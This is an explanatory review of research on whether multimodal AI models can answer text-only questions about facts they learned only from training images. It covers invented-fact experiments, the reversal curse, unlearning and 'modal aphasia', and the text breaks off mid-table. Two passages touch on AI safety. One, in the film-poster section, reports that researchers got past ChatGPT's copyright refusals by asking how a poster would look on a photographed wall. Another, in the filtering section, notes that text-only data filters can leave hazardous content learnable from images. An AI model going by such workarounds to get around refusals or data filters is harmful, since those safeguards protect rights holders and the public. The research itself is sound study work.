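# Whether knowledge learned from images can be recalled through text-only questions

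## What the question asks and how multimodal models learn from images

Multimodal models are neural networks that take in more than one kind of data, usually text and images, and in many recent systems video and sound. Developers train them on web pages, captioned photographs, scanned documents and film clips. A model can learn facts from the text and later use them to answer typed questions. It is less clear whether it can also answer a text-only question about a fact that appeared in a training image but nowhere in the training text.

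*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented facts. In one example, the training pictures show the jersey of a fictional person named Arvenbrock with a 10 on it. The accompanying prompts, such as "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey", name the owner but not the number. After training, the researchers ask the model in text, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?", without attaching a picture.

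Arvenbrock's number is an *image-only fact*, meaning that it appears in the pixels of training images but nowhere in the training text, including captions. The typed question is a *text-only query* because the model receives only words and answers in words. A correct answer would be *cross-modal transfer*, which means using something learned in one modality (here images) in another (here text).

Recalling something learned from images in training is easy to confuse with reading an image in the input. If a user uploads a photograph of the jersey and asks for the number, the model only needs to read the digits in the photograph. Benchmarks of visual ability mostly test this kind of reading, so a high score on them is no evidence about what a model can recall from its training images.

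Or suppose that a match report in the training text gave Arvenbrock's number. A correct answer would then be ordinary recall from text, even if the model had also processed a thousand pictures of the jersey. A picture can also prompt recall from text. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, showed an early multimodal model a photograph of an aeroplane with the question "who invented this?", and the model could bring up the Wright brothers. It had learned the name from text-only articles, since its image-caption dataset replaces proper names with general words such as "person". The model was using knowledge from text to answer a question about a picture, whereas the jersey test measures whether a model can use knowledge from pictures to answer a question when no picture is present.

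### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers in which each position can use information from earlier positions. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. In a multimodal model, this transformer is called the *language backbone*, and it processes visual tokens as well as text.

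*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, uses a simple set-up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and each of the 256 patches yields one vector. The network that turns an image into vectors a language model can take in is called the *vision encoder*. Developers usually train it beforehand on pictures and captions, so that each vector carries information about what a patch depicts as well as its colours. Some systems then shorten the sequence of vectors. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors then enter the backbone's input like the vector of any other token, according to *A failure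 of Imagination* (2026).

These visual tokens exist only when the input includes a picture. The vision encoder does not run on a text-only query, so the model cannot use anything that training stored only in the encoder. For the model to answer "10", training on the pictures must have changed weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that the model also uses to process text, and changed them so that the words "Arvenbrock's jersey" can lead it to produce the number.

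### Three families of model

The model's design determines which weights can change during training on images. An *adapter-based model* joins a pretrained language model to a pretrained vision encoder through a small connecting network. This approach remains common. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many multimodal models add vision to a language model trained only on text.

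Frozen, a model by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, is an early relative of this design. Its developers trained only the vision encoder and left every weight of the 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged. Training on pictures could not teach Frozen anything it could repeat in answer to a text-only question, because the part that handles text was the same before and after. Qwen3-VL's developers also left the language model unchanged in the first stage, when they trained only the merger between encoder and backbone on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model in three more stages of roughly 1 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens. From the second stage on, training on a picture of a jersey can change the backbone's weights.

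A *natively multimodal model* learns from text and images together from an early stage of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text material. Instead of a pretrained vision encoder, the model uses a single layer to map image patches to vectors, and the backbone does all further processing. Because training on images begins before the language model is finished, visual and textual knowledge could in principle be stored in the same weights from the start, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

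A *unified model* both reads and generates images. It may have either kind of history, because the name refers only to what the model can do. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* notes that most existing unified models are retrofits of pretrained language or multimodal models. The three that Li and colleagues trained on the jerseys differ considerably. GLM-Omni began as a vision-language model that could not generate images. BAGEL has separate branches for understanding and generation, while SenseNova-U1 works on pixels without a separate pretrained encoder. These differences could affect the jersey results, because what a model learns in the weights it uses to generate images may not help much when it answers questions with other weights.

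Papers disagree about which models count as native. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, count Qwen3-VL as native because features from its encoder enter a joint multimodal backbone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists it among systems that align pretrained parts with each other, which is the adapter-based design. An, Lu and colleagues also compare only models with a public architecture, which excludes the leading commercial systems. For image-only facts, it is more useful to know when the backbone's weights were trainable, and under what objective, than which label a model carries.

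### What each training objective rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct output. The two main ways to set up this training with pictures and text reward the model for learning different parts of the jersey example.

*Understanding training* has an image as input and text as the target. For an image x and a text made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

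−Σₗ log p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁).

Lowering this loss makes each word of the text more probable, given the picture and the preceding words. The loss is summed over text tokens only. When the picture shows the jersey and the target is "This is Arvenbrock's jersey", training reinforces whatever helps the model get from the picture to the name. If the 10 helps distinguish this jersey from others, the model may learn that a jersey with this look and a 10 on it belongs to Arvenbrock. But in at least some of the pictures that Li and colleagues made, the player's name is printed in capitals above the number, so a model in understanding training could read the name and ignore the digits. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of training on 100 invented people. The input was a portrait with a question about the person's name,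 and the target was the name.

Several groups have argued that models trained with this loss lose visual detail. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss contains no incentive to preserve image content in the visual tokens. According to *VIVAS* (2026), models tend to discard fine detail that the target text does not require. Both papers propose a remedy, which this diagnosis helps justify. But the core of the argument follows from the formula, because a detail that makes no word of the target easier to predict does not lower the loss.

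*Generation training* has text as input and an image as the target. Its loss is −log p(x | y), or a substitute for it, and falls as the model gets closer to producing the training image from the prompt. Some models predict the image as a sequence of discrete tokens, as they would words. Others learn to turn random noise into the image in small steps. Either way, when the prompt is "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey", the jersey has to show the number 10, and a model that draws 23 incurs a loss on the wrong pixels. Generation training therefore rewards linking the name to the number, which answering the typed question also requires, but it does not reward writing the number as text.

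So neither objective trains the model on the typed question. In understanding training the model produces words, but it goes from a picture to a name. Generation training goes from a name to a number, which the model produces as pixels. Neither includes an example in which the words "Arvenbrock's jersey" come first and a written "10" follows, so to answer correctly the model must generalise to a case that was not in its training. It may well fail, and *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the "reversal curse" in language models, which often fail to state a relation in the reverse of the direction in which they learned it.

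### Why "image-only" is hard to guarantee

Ordinary training data must contain many image-only facts. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) observes that captions may omit important visual details and that some visual content is hard to convey in text. It is harder to show that a particular fact is image-only, because pictures on the web come with captions, file descriptions and surrounding page text, any of which might state the fact. Question-and-answer data can also put it into words. For example, the question "What number is Arvenbrock wearing?" with the answer "10" gives the number in text, even though a picture accompanies it.

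Developers also add text of their own. The Qwen team replaced sparse captions, such as generic file descriptions, with a language model's descriptions of an object's visual attributes and surroundings. They also prepared tens of millions of examples for text recognition, and for long documents they placed page images before the text of those pages. These steps are good practice for building a capable model, and they turn information in images into training text on a large scale. If a developer deleted every sentence that mentions Arvenbrock's number, a captioning model could put it back when describing the jersey.

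Models can also answer correctly by guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had reached with the images. The researchers then fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, again without images. Using only patterns in the questions and answers, it beat both the multimodal models and the radiologists on held-out questions. These benchmarks test how well models read images, not what they remember from them, but guessing can raise scores on memory tests too. For example, a model that answers "10" whenever it is asked for a footballer's shirt number will sometimes be right.

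### What a clean test needs

Four controls deal with most of these problems.

- The entities should be inventions. Li and colleagues placed theirs in a fictional world so that no earlier association could supply the answer, as it would for the colour of an apple.
- Someone has to check the text for leaks. Li and colleagues had a language model review captions and entity names for anything that stated or hinted at the answer. One caption, for the jersey of another fictional player, describes the mesh, the white trim and the lettering of the name. It mentions a large number in the centre and does not say which.
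- The score needs a chance baseline. The invented badges have five possible shapes, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Jersey numbers run from 0 to 99, which makes chance 1%.
- There must be proof that the model learned the fact at all. Otherwise a wrong answer could mean that the number never entered the model, or that it is there and the question fails to retrieve it.

The chance baseline matters even when it is small. Li and colleagues set it to zero for jersey numbers. But if a model guesses uniformly, with a 1% chance of being right on each of 50 jerseys, the probability of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, so a single correct answer is weak evidence. Telling a model to guess is also an unreliable way to estimate the baseline. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy was markedly lower under that instruction than when the image was simply left out, so a baseline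 measured this way can be too low.

A better comparison is a twin model that never had the visual content. Wu and colleagues trained such twins with the same architecture and the same text in the same order, but replaced every image vector with a blank padding vector. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had earlier trained a version of their model on blacked-out images. That version scored 26.2% on a standard test of questions about pictures, and the version with real images scored 29.5%, so little of that score depended on the images.

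If a model can generate images, researchers can test whether it has learned a fact by asking it to draw it. Li and colleagues ask for a picture of the jersey and check the number on it. They call the share of planted facts that a model depicts correctly its *visual accessibility*, and the share that it states correctly in answer to text-only queries its *textual accessibility*. In their experiments, visual accessibility was on average far higher than textual accessibility. Aerni and colleagues use the term *modal aphasia* for a model's failure to put into words what it can draw correctly from memory. Models that cannot draw can be tested on recognition instead. Wen and colleagues checked whether their model could name an invented person from a portrait that was not in the training set.

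How much a failure on text-only questions proves depends partly on how the model was trained. A model that has just been trained to generate images may fail because of the question format, so Li and colleagues mixed 10,000 unrelated questions with written answers into the training data. Poor recall in text would also be expected if training changed only the vision components. Aerni and colleagues ruled this out by updating only the language backbone, so whatever their models learned was stored in the network that also processes text.

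### Filtering, and the kinds of evidence

The answer matters to developers who want to keep a model from learning certain hazardous material. They can apply a *text filter*, which removes documents with unwanted content from the training text before training. If the images go in unfiltered and typed questions can retrieve what they show, the filter protects less than it seems to. Aerni and colleagues raise a version of this concern, that filtering a single modality could leave unsafe concepts in a model's memory. If typed questions rarely retrieve facts learned only from images, they expose less of this material, though a model that can generate images may still reveal it in a picture.

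The most direct evidence on Arvenbrock's number comes from experiments that plant invented facts in images and ask for them in words. Some of these experiments add *bridging examples*, which link drawing and answering for some entities, to test whether access improves for the others. Comparisons of pretraining runs with and without visual data are less direct but closer to how real models are trained. They measure whether images change text-only performance overall, but cannot trace any one fact from an image to an answer.

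Researchers can inspect a model's internals to locate the weights that hold a fact and test whether text input reaches them. Comparisons of separately trained vision and language models provide less direct evidence. They measure *representational similarity*, the degree to which two models arrange the same items in the same way in their internal vector spaces. A close match would make transfer easier to explain but would not show that it happens. Researchers also pose identical problems as text and as pictures and measure the *modality gap*, the difference in accuracy between the two. The model is given the content in these tests, so the results bear on memory only by analogy.

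Images that contain text and videos without narration need separate treatment. A model that learns to transcribe screenshots, scanned pages and slides may turn a fact that appeared only in an image into text. A video without narration can show a whole procedure, and to describe it later, a model would have to recover the order of the steps as well as what each one looks like.

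## Experiments in which the image is the model's input

A direct test of recall from training images is to train a model to answer questions about pictures, then ask it about the same subjects in text without the pictures. Wen and colleagues did this with their 100 invented people, using understanding training.

### Naming people from portraits

Each person began as a profile that set their demographic identity, gender, age range, clothes, accessories, hair, facial expression and background. Google's image generator Imagen 3 turned the profile into portraits. Gemini 2.0 then wrote descriptions from the portraits and the profile, in the tone of someone describing a friend. Each person had 100 portraits and 100 descriptions for training, plus one more of each for testing. The researchers also gave each person a unique name and a random three-digit "favourite number", which they used in later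 experiments.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open vision-language model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices whose product here has a rank of at most 32. The researchers trained one copy of the model only on portraits, each with the question "Based on the image, what is the person's name?", and another copy only on descriptions, with a matching question. The target answer was always the person's name.

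After training, each copy had to name people from the held-out portrait and from the held-out description. For the copy trained only on portraits, the description is a text-only query. For example, it might have to name a man from a paragraph that describes him as having glasses and long red hair and wearing a pink shirt. The text in its fine-tuning data never mentioned glasses or red hair, so it could have learned what he looked like only from the portraits.

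The name, however, was in the training text, as the answer to every question about him. The model has to go from an appearance to a name, as it did in training, and never has to put into words something it has only seen. The equivalent for the jersey would be to describe a shirt with white trim and a 10 on it and ask whose it is. "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" instead gives the name and asks for what the picture showed. Wen and colleagues did not ask their models what a named person looks like.

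The experiments did test transfer between portraits and written descriptions, and the models transferred a good deal. Most of the results are in plots, and the paper states accuracies only for models that also learned the favourite numbers. Of these, the models that had learned names from portraits named 62–68% of the people from a written description and all of them from a new portrait. Those that had learned names from descriptions named 35–36% from a portrait and all of them from a new description.

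The portrait-trained models were right about four times as often as they would have been by guessing from each person's identity and gender. Wen and colleagues generated names to suit these two traits, and the eight identities and two genders make 16 groups. A model that had memorised the 100 names and guessed within the right group would be right about 16% of the time. Training on portraits must therefore have changed weights that the model also uses for text.

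### What raises accuracy and what narrows the gap

To compare models at different stages of training, Wen and colleagues plot accuracy in the modality of training (the source) against accuracy in the other modality (the target). If the points lie near a straight line through the origin, then

target accuracy ≈ r × source accuracy,

and the slope r measures how much of the learning carries over. A model that recalled facts equally well in both modalities would lie on the diagonal, where r = 1. Both kinds of training fell well below it, and the portrait-trained models came closer than the description-trained ones.

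The researchers then tried to raise r. At first they trained on a single portrait of each person, and accuracy began to fall after 25 passes because the model was overfitting to that picture. Using a new portrait in each pass solved this and brought accuracy on unseen portraits close to 100%, but the slope hardly changed. Larger versions of Gemma-3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were more accurate in both modalities, again with nearly the same slope. Instructions such as "Try to recall knowledge learned from another domain" made no significant difference either.

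When the model trained on varied inputs, accuracy in the other modality kept rising after accuracy in the training modality was nearly perfect, especially from image to text. The slope doesn't capture this, because these points cluster at the right-hand edge of the plot. So extra pictures of a person can improve recall in words even when they no longer improve recognition, and a benchmark that tests the model only on pictures would not detect the improvement.

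Wen and colleagues did raise the slope by adding a captioning task, which used held-out portraits from the same synthetic collection and their descriptions. Accuracy in the other modality was then consistently higher for the same source accuracy. Captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, gave no similar benefit. The portrait captions presumably strengthened the links the model needs between portraits of this kind and the words used to describe them. A developer's training data contains captions for many common kinds of picture, so transfer may be better for those than for specialised images with few captions.

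### The same question in reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect much worse results when the question starts from the name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

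The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well only when the question followed the order of training:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model learned each fact with the name before the description. When the researchers then gave it the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders did not help, and neither did a larger dataset. The failure concerns facts stored in the weights, but a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

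Wen and colleagues' portrait training puts the appearance first and the name last, as in the top row, and their test keeps that order. If the pattern also holds when the appearance comes as an image, a model that can name 65% of people from a description might be unable to state the hair colour of any of them when given their names.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the part of training that makes reversal possible. They included Gemma-3 4B, the model used in the portrait experiment. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reversed questions was near 0%, even though most of the facts in training appeared in both directions. They then hid parts of each fact during training and had the model restore them. Gemma now correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words.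 But when the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where they could run this check. A model seems to learn to answer with an item only if training has made it predict that item from the relevant cue.

Portrait training never rewards the model for producing "red hair" or "glasses", so by this account it should struggle to describe the person when asked. This is an extrapolation, because both studies of reversal used only text. It also depends on the question being a fair inverse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always give a question that the statement answers. The swap would work here, since each invented person has one profile and therefore one hair colour. Generation training, which Li and colleagues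 used for the jerseys, does make the appearance a target, but only as pixels.

### Starting from the name

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on questions of this form by combining the portrait task with a second task, in which the model learned each person's favourite number from a description, a portrait or the name. The table gives accuracies on text-only queries for the models that learned names from portraits.

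| Second task in training | Description → name | Description → number | Name → number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description → number | 68% | 100% (trained) | 7% |
| Portrait → number | 62% | 50% | 7% |
| Name → number | 64% | 27% | 99% (trained) |

When shown a new portrait, the model in the middle row could give either the name or the number without a mistake. When given the name in text and asked for the number, it was right 7% of the time. To answer, it would have to go from the name back to the face, and then from the face to the number.

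Accuracy was much higher on a chain without a backward step. The model in the bottom row had learned names from portraits and numbers from names, and it gave the right number for 65% of new portraits, although it had never trained on a portrait and a number together. This contrast suggests that the backward step is a large part of the difficulty. It cannot be all of it, because a model that learned the same forward chain from descriptions alone reached only 11%. Models often fail to combine two facts they learned separately, whatever the modality, which Wen and colleagues call the "multi-hop curse".

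The model had learned to write each number in that table as text, so those numbers were not image-only facts. In another experiment, the researchers printed each person's favourite number on the training portraits and trained the model only to give the name. No text stated the numbers, so they were image-only facts, close to the jersey example. When the researchers tried to extract the numbers directly, the success rate was near zero in all cases.

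The model still retained some information about the numbers from training. Wen and colleagues printed either the right number or another person's number on a test portrait and compared the model's loss when it predicted the name. They summarised the difference as an AUC, which here is the probability that the loss distinguishes the right number from a wrong one in a randomly chosen pair. The AUC rose from about 50% (chance) to about 70% after 100 epochs. The model had evidently learned to use the number as a weak clue to the name, but this is of little use to someone who types the name and wants the number. Wen and colleagues also gave the model the number in an image, so this test does not measure text-only recall.

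### Transfer to facts the model did not train on

Another fine-tuning study, *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), appears to find the opposite asymmetry. Its benchmark covers everyday culture in 16 countries and regions. A text question might name a food and ask which of four regions it comes from. In the visual version, a generated picture replaces the food's name. The researchers fine-tuned four models on one version and tested them on the other.

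| Model | Text questions, before and after training on visual ones | Visual questions, before and after training on text ones |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 44.22% → 52.82% (+8.60) | 63.63% → 78.35% (+14.72) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.83% → 51.66% (+3.83) | 85.25% → 91.06% (+5.81) |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 51.39% → 53.72% (+2.33) | 52.67% → 92.60% (+39.93) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 51.73% → 52.91% (+1.18) | 80.64% → 84.78% (+4.14) |
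| Mean | 48.79% → 52.78% (+3.98) | 70.55% → 86.70% (+16.15) |

All four models improved on text questions after visual training and on visual questions after text training, and each gained more on the visual questions. PaliGemma2 accounts for much of the difference between the mean gains. Without it, the other three models gained an average of about 8 points on visual questions and about 4.5 on text questions.

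These gains do not measure recall of planted facts. Tan and colleagues used 250 question templates for training and a different 63 for testing, so no fact from training came up in the test. The gains must have come from something more general, such as practice in linking an item to a region and choosing among four options. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, asked about the same people in training and testing, so the two sets of results can both be right.

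The pictures may also make the visual questions easier. Across the twelve models that Tan and colleagues evaluated without fine-tuning, accuracy averaged 69.8% on visual questions and 52.0% on the matching text questions. The image generator's prompt included the region, so its pictures may contain regional clues beyond the item itself. A model trained on such pictures can learn to use clues that the text questions lack. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that visual training may lead a model to rely too much on visual features.

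Knowledge from text should be available for pictures because the language model already contains it, and training only has to link pictures to it. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) froze both the language model and the image encoder and trained only the connection between them. The combined model could name the broader category of an object in a picture, such as calling a robin a bird, even when its training with images had never included that category. For knowledge from images to be available in text-only questions, training has to change the language model itself.

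### Removing a fact in one modality

Researchers can also study transfer through unlearning, which is further training that aims to stop a model from using chosen facts. If unlearning with images also changes the model's answers to text-only questions, the ways it recalls a fact from an image and from text must have something in common.

Wen and colleagues made models unlearn people's names by continuing their training with a new name for each person. When they taught the new names in the same modality as the original ones, accuracy on the old names fell by a similar proportion for portraits and descriptions. So when a model had learned the original names from portraits, retraining it with portraits also removed those names from its answers to written descriptions. Retraining it with descriptions worked mainly for descriptions, and the model could still give the old names for most of the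 portraits.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on 250 real people, places, films and other entities that the models already knew. In the text version of the training data, for example, a passage names Taylor Swift and states where she was born. In the image version, the same passage calls her "the person in the picture". The researchers tried four unlearning methods, each with LoRA and with all weights trainable, and then asked the models for the facts with and without images.

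One method, negative preference optimisation, trains the model to give the chosen passages less probability. With all weights of Qwen3-VL-8B trainable, image training reduced accuracy by 45% on visual questions and 26% on text questions, relative to the original model. Text training reduced it by 41% on text questions and 14% on visual ones. The reduction was thus about 19 points smaller when image training was tested with text questions, and 27 points smaller when text training was tested with visual ones. Over all eight combinations of method and training, these gaps averaged 12.2 and 21.2 points. The asymmetry was in the same direction in the portrait experiment.

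Some of the apparent transfer is general damage to the model. In the same example, image training lowered accuracy on text questions by 22.2 points for the entities the model was meant to forget and by 12.5 points for those it was meant to retain, so about 10 points of the drop are specific to the targets. Text training lowered accuracy on visual questions by 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 for the others. None of that drop is specific to the targets, so the asymmetry between image and text training is sharper after correcting for general damage.

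Liu and colleagues' image version is still weaker evidence on image-only facts than the portraits are. Its passages state the birthplace in words, and the picture only replaces the name. The models had also learned the facts in pretraining, from sources that nobody can trace. The results suggest that a picture of Taylor Swift and her written name lead to some of the same stored knowledge, but they don't show whether a model can state something that it has only seen.

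The direction of the question also matters in unlearning. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, trained models on 60 synthetic people and then made them unlearn five. They looked at facts that a model could originally recall both from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After unlearning aimed at the language side of three Qwen3-VL models, the models could still recall the attribute from the person for 17%, 40% and 4% of these facts, and the person from the attribute for 67%, 100% and 60%. The sample is small, and the direction that survives can differ in other model families. But the result fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models appear to store a fact and its reverse separately.

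Earlier benchmarks had already shown that unlearning results in one modality poorly predict results in the other. In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024), unlearning on images and text together worked better on classification questions than unlearning on text alone. In *CLEAR* (2024), the ranking of methods within a single modality correlated only loosely with their ranking on multimodal data, at 0.7 and 0.2 for the two modalities. The asymmetry also depends on what the model is supposed to unlearn. When Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, trained models to stop giving harmful responses, the effect transferred better from text to images than from images to text. Learning to refuse in general may transfer differently from forgetting a particular fact.

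Knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model instead of removing it, could provide a similar test. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) tests the opposite direction: whether a model draws pictures that match a fact edited in text, with and without a step in which the model first writes out what it knows. To run an equivalent test for image-only facts, researchers would edit a fact using pictures and then ask the model for the new fact in words.

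### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning on invented facts is enough to show that a model of this kind can answer text-only questions using facts it learned from images. It is harder to infer from fine-tuning results how often this transfer happens in pretraining.

The number of repetitions differs from pretraining. Training on 100 portraits of each of 100 people gives 10,000 examples, or 625 updates at Wen and colleagues' batch size of 16, and every example trains the model to give a name. In pretraining, a rare fact may appear in one picture among billions of unrelated examples, while famous subjects appear far more than 100 times. The experiment could therefore overstate recall for obscure facts and understate it for common ones.

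Before the experiment, Gemma-3 could already connect red hair in a picture with the words "red hair", so it only had to attach a new name to features it could recognise in both forms. A model has less relevant knowledge to use when a picture shows an unfamiliar mechanism whose parts it cannot name, or when it sees the picture early in pretraining, before it has learned to connect pictures and words. Wen and colleagues' results with captions suggest that this connection matters a lot.

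Fine-tuning experiments can also underestimate what a model could learn from pretraining. Wen and colleagues presented each fact in one format, whereas pretraining data may include a portrait with a caption, a question about the person's clothes and a prompt for generating their picture. Some of these formats train the model to produce a person's appearance from their name. A model trained on the same fact in several formats could learn to answer questions that the portrait-trained model could not.

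There is at least some evidence of the reversal curse from both fine-tuning and pretraining. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning because pretraining is expensive, but they also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They could not inspect its training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid some questions about private individuals. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things are mentioned very often and most are mentioned rarely. A rare fact may well appear in only one order, however large the corpus is.

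The same is likely to hold for pictures. A pretraining set may contain many pictures of some people or objects, with captions that describe them in many ways, but only one or two pictures of most others, with captions that give little more than a name. Wen and colleagues got their 62–68% with 100 portraits per person and a question in the same direction as the training. There is little reason to expect a rate close to that for an obscure subject that appears in one picture, when the question starts from the name.

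## Experiments in which the image is the model's output

Generation training goes from the name to the appearance, as does the typed question about Arvenbrock's jersey. The portrait-trained models failed because the question reversed the order of their training. If the order of training were the main obstacle to text-only recall, generation training should remove it.

In most experiments, unified models that learn to draw a fact reliably still fail to state it in text. For some kinds of fact, a small amount of extra training that links drawing to answering helps a lot.

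### Nine film posters

Aerni and colleagues first looked for modal aphasia in a commercial system. They chose film posters because websites often show a famous poster but rarely describe it in detail. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw nine posters from memory, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception* and *Back to the Future*. In separate conversations they asked it to describe the same posters without mentioning anything that was not in them. ChatGPT often refused to draw a poster on copyright grounds, so the researchers sent it a photograph of a white wall and asked how the poster would look on it.

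Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, compared the results with the originals and drew up a list of requirements for each poster. The researchers checked these lists by hand. On the poster for the second Harry Potter film, for example, Harry should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor. ChatGPT's drawings failed about 6% of the requirements, and its descriptions failed about 45%. It described Harry holding a lit wand on that poster and included Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom is on it.

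The figure of 45% is somewhat inflated because the lists include negative requirements, such as that Snape should not appear. The grader compiled these from things ChatGPT had made up. The drawings contained no major inventions, so the negative requirements came from the descriptions, which then failed nearly all of them. Without these requirements, in the one round of grading for which the paper gives full counts, the descriptions failed 43 of 122 requirements (35%) and the drawings failed 6 (5%), still a sevenfold difference. Some of the 43 failures are omissions, and a description can leave out a detail that the model could have supplied. But ChatGPT also described 24 details wrongly, compared with 3 that it drew wrongly.

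Some reviews and fan sites must describe the film posters, so the posters are not image-only facts. Any such text should have improved the model's descriptions, so it cannot explain why they were so much worse than its drawings. A more serious limitation is that the result comes from a single system, GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok 3 and 4 could not reproduce the posters, so they could not be tested for modal aphasia. OpenAI has also not published GPT-5's architecture. Aerni and colleagues argue from its image-editing abilities that it represents text and images in a shared space, but a separate image generator may store some of the visual detail. The language model would then be unable to describe that detail.

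Nobody appears to have repeated the poster test on a commercial model newer than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. The closest thing to a replication is the benchmark in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asks each question twice, once for a written answer and once for a picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 95% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in writing and 63% in pictures. BAGEL, one of the models from the jersey experiment, scored 88% and 59%. So unified models do not generally answer more accurately in pictures than in writing. The posters are a special case because the model has probably processed the picture many times but a full description rarely or never.

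### Invented faces and invented words

To control what the models learned, Aerni and colleagues trained two unified models with public weights, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), to draw 600 invented people from their names. The portraits cover every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options exactly once, so knowing that "Halsey Welson" has red hair gives no clue to that person's eye colour. The names are also random, so a model that cannot recall the portrait has to guess, with about a 20% chance of being right.

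The batch size and number of steps imply that Janus-Pro trained on each portrait about 100 times. After training, both models drew the faces accurately from the names. The researchers then gave each name in text and asked four multiple-choice questions about the person's appearance. Accuracy was just over 20%, about a third of the accuracy for drawing. Each trained model was asked 2,400 questions, so bad luck cannot explain the low accuracy.

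Poor language skills do not fully explain it either. Both models scored about the same on a short general-knowledge test before and after training. Harmon is weak at text tasks, and the researchers discarded answers that they could not match to one of the options, which probably inflates its score. But they also gave Harmon an easier version of the questions, which replaced the name with a description of the portrait and listed the attributes in German so that Harmon could not simply match words. Harmon did clearly better than chance, so it could answer this kind of question when the prompt contained the information.

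These models might have memorised each portrait as a whole, without separating hair from eyes. A second experiment tested this with 840 abstract images, each combining a shape, a position, a background colour and a background pattern. Each of these properties has a made-up name, and the prompt for an image consists of its four names. The researchers trained both models on 672 combinations and kept 168 for testing. Both models drew most of the new combinations correctly, so they must have learned which visual property each word refers to. But they did little better than guessing when asked what the words meant, such as which colour "pectatinul" stands for.

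Aerni and colleagues suggest that modal aphasia varies with the type of concept. Janus-Pro named about 23% of shapes correctly, against 14% by chance. It did worse than chance at naming positions, though it drew them correctly 97% of the time. These differences may be noise. The researchers asked about each of the seven shapes once in each of three training runs, so 23% is about 5 right answers out of 21, and guessing would give 3 on average.

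### Seven kinds of invented fact

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of 350 facts, with 50 in each of seven categories: the colour of a font, the number of items in a collection, the shape of a badge, the larger country on a map, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, the number on a jersey and the title of a book. About 25 pictures show each fact in different settings. The table gives the percentage of facts each model stated correctly in text and the percentage it drew correctly, after generation training and the unrelated practice questions.

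| Category | Chance | BAGEL, stated / drawn | GLM-Omni, stated / drawn | SenseNova-U1, stated / drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16.7 | 14 / 20 | 16 / 70 | 20 / 32 |
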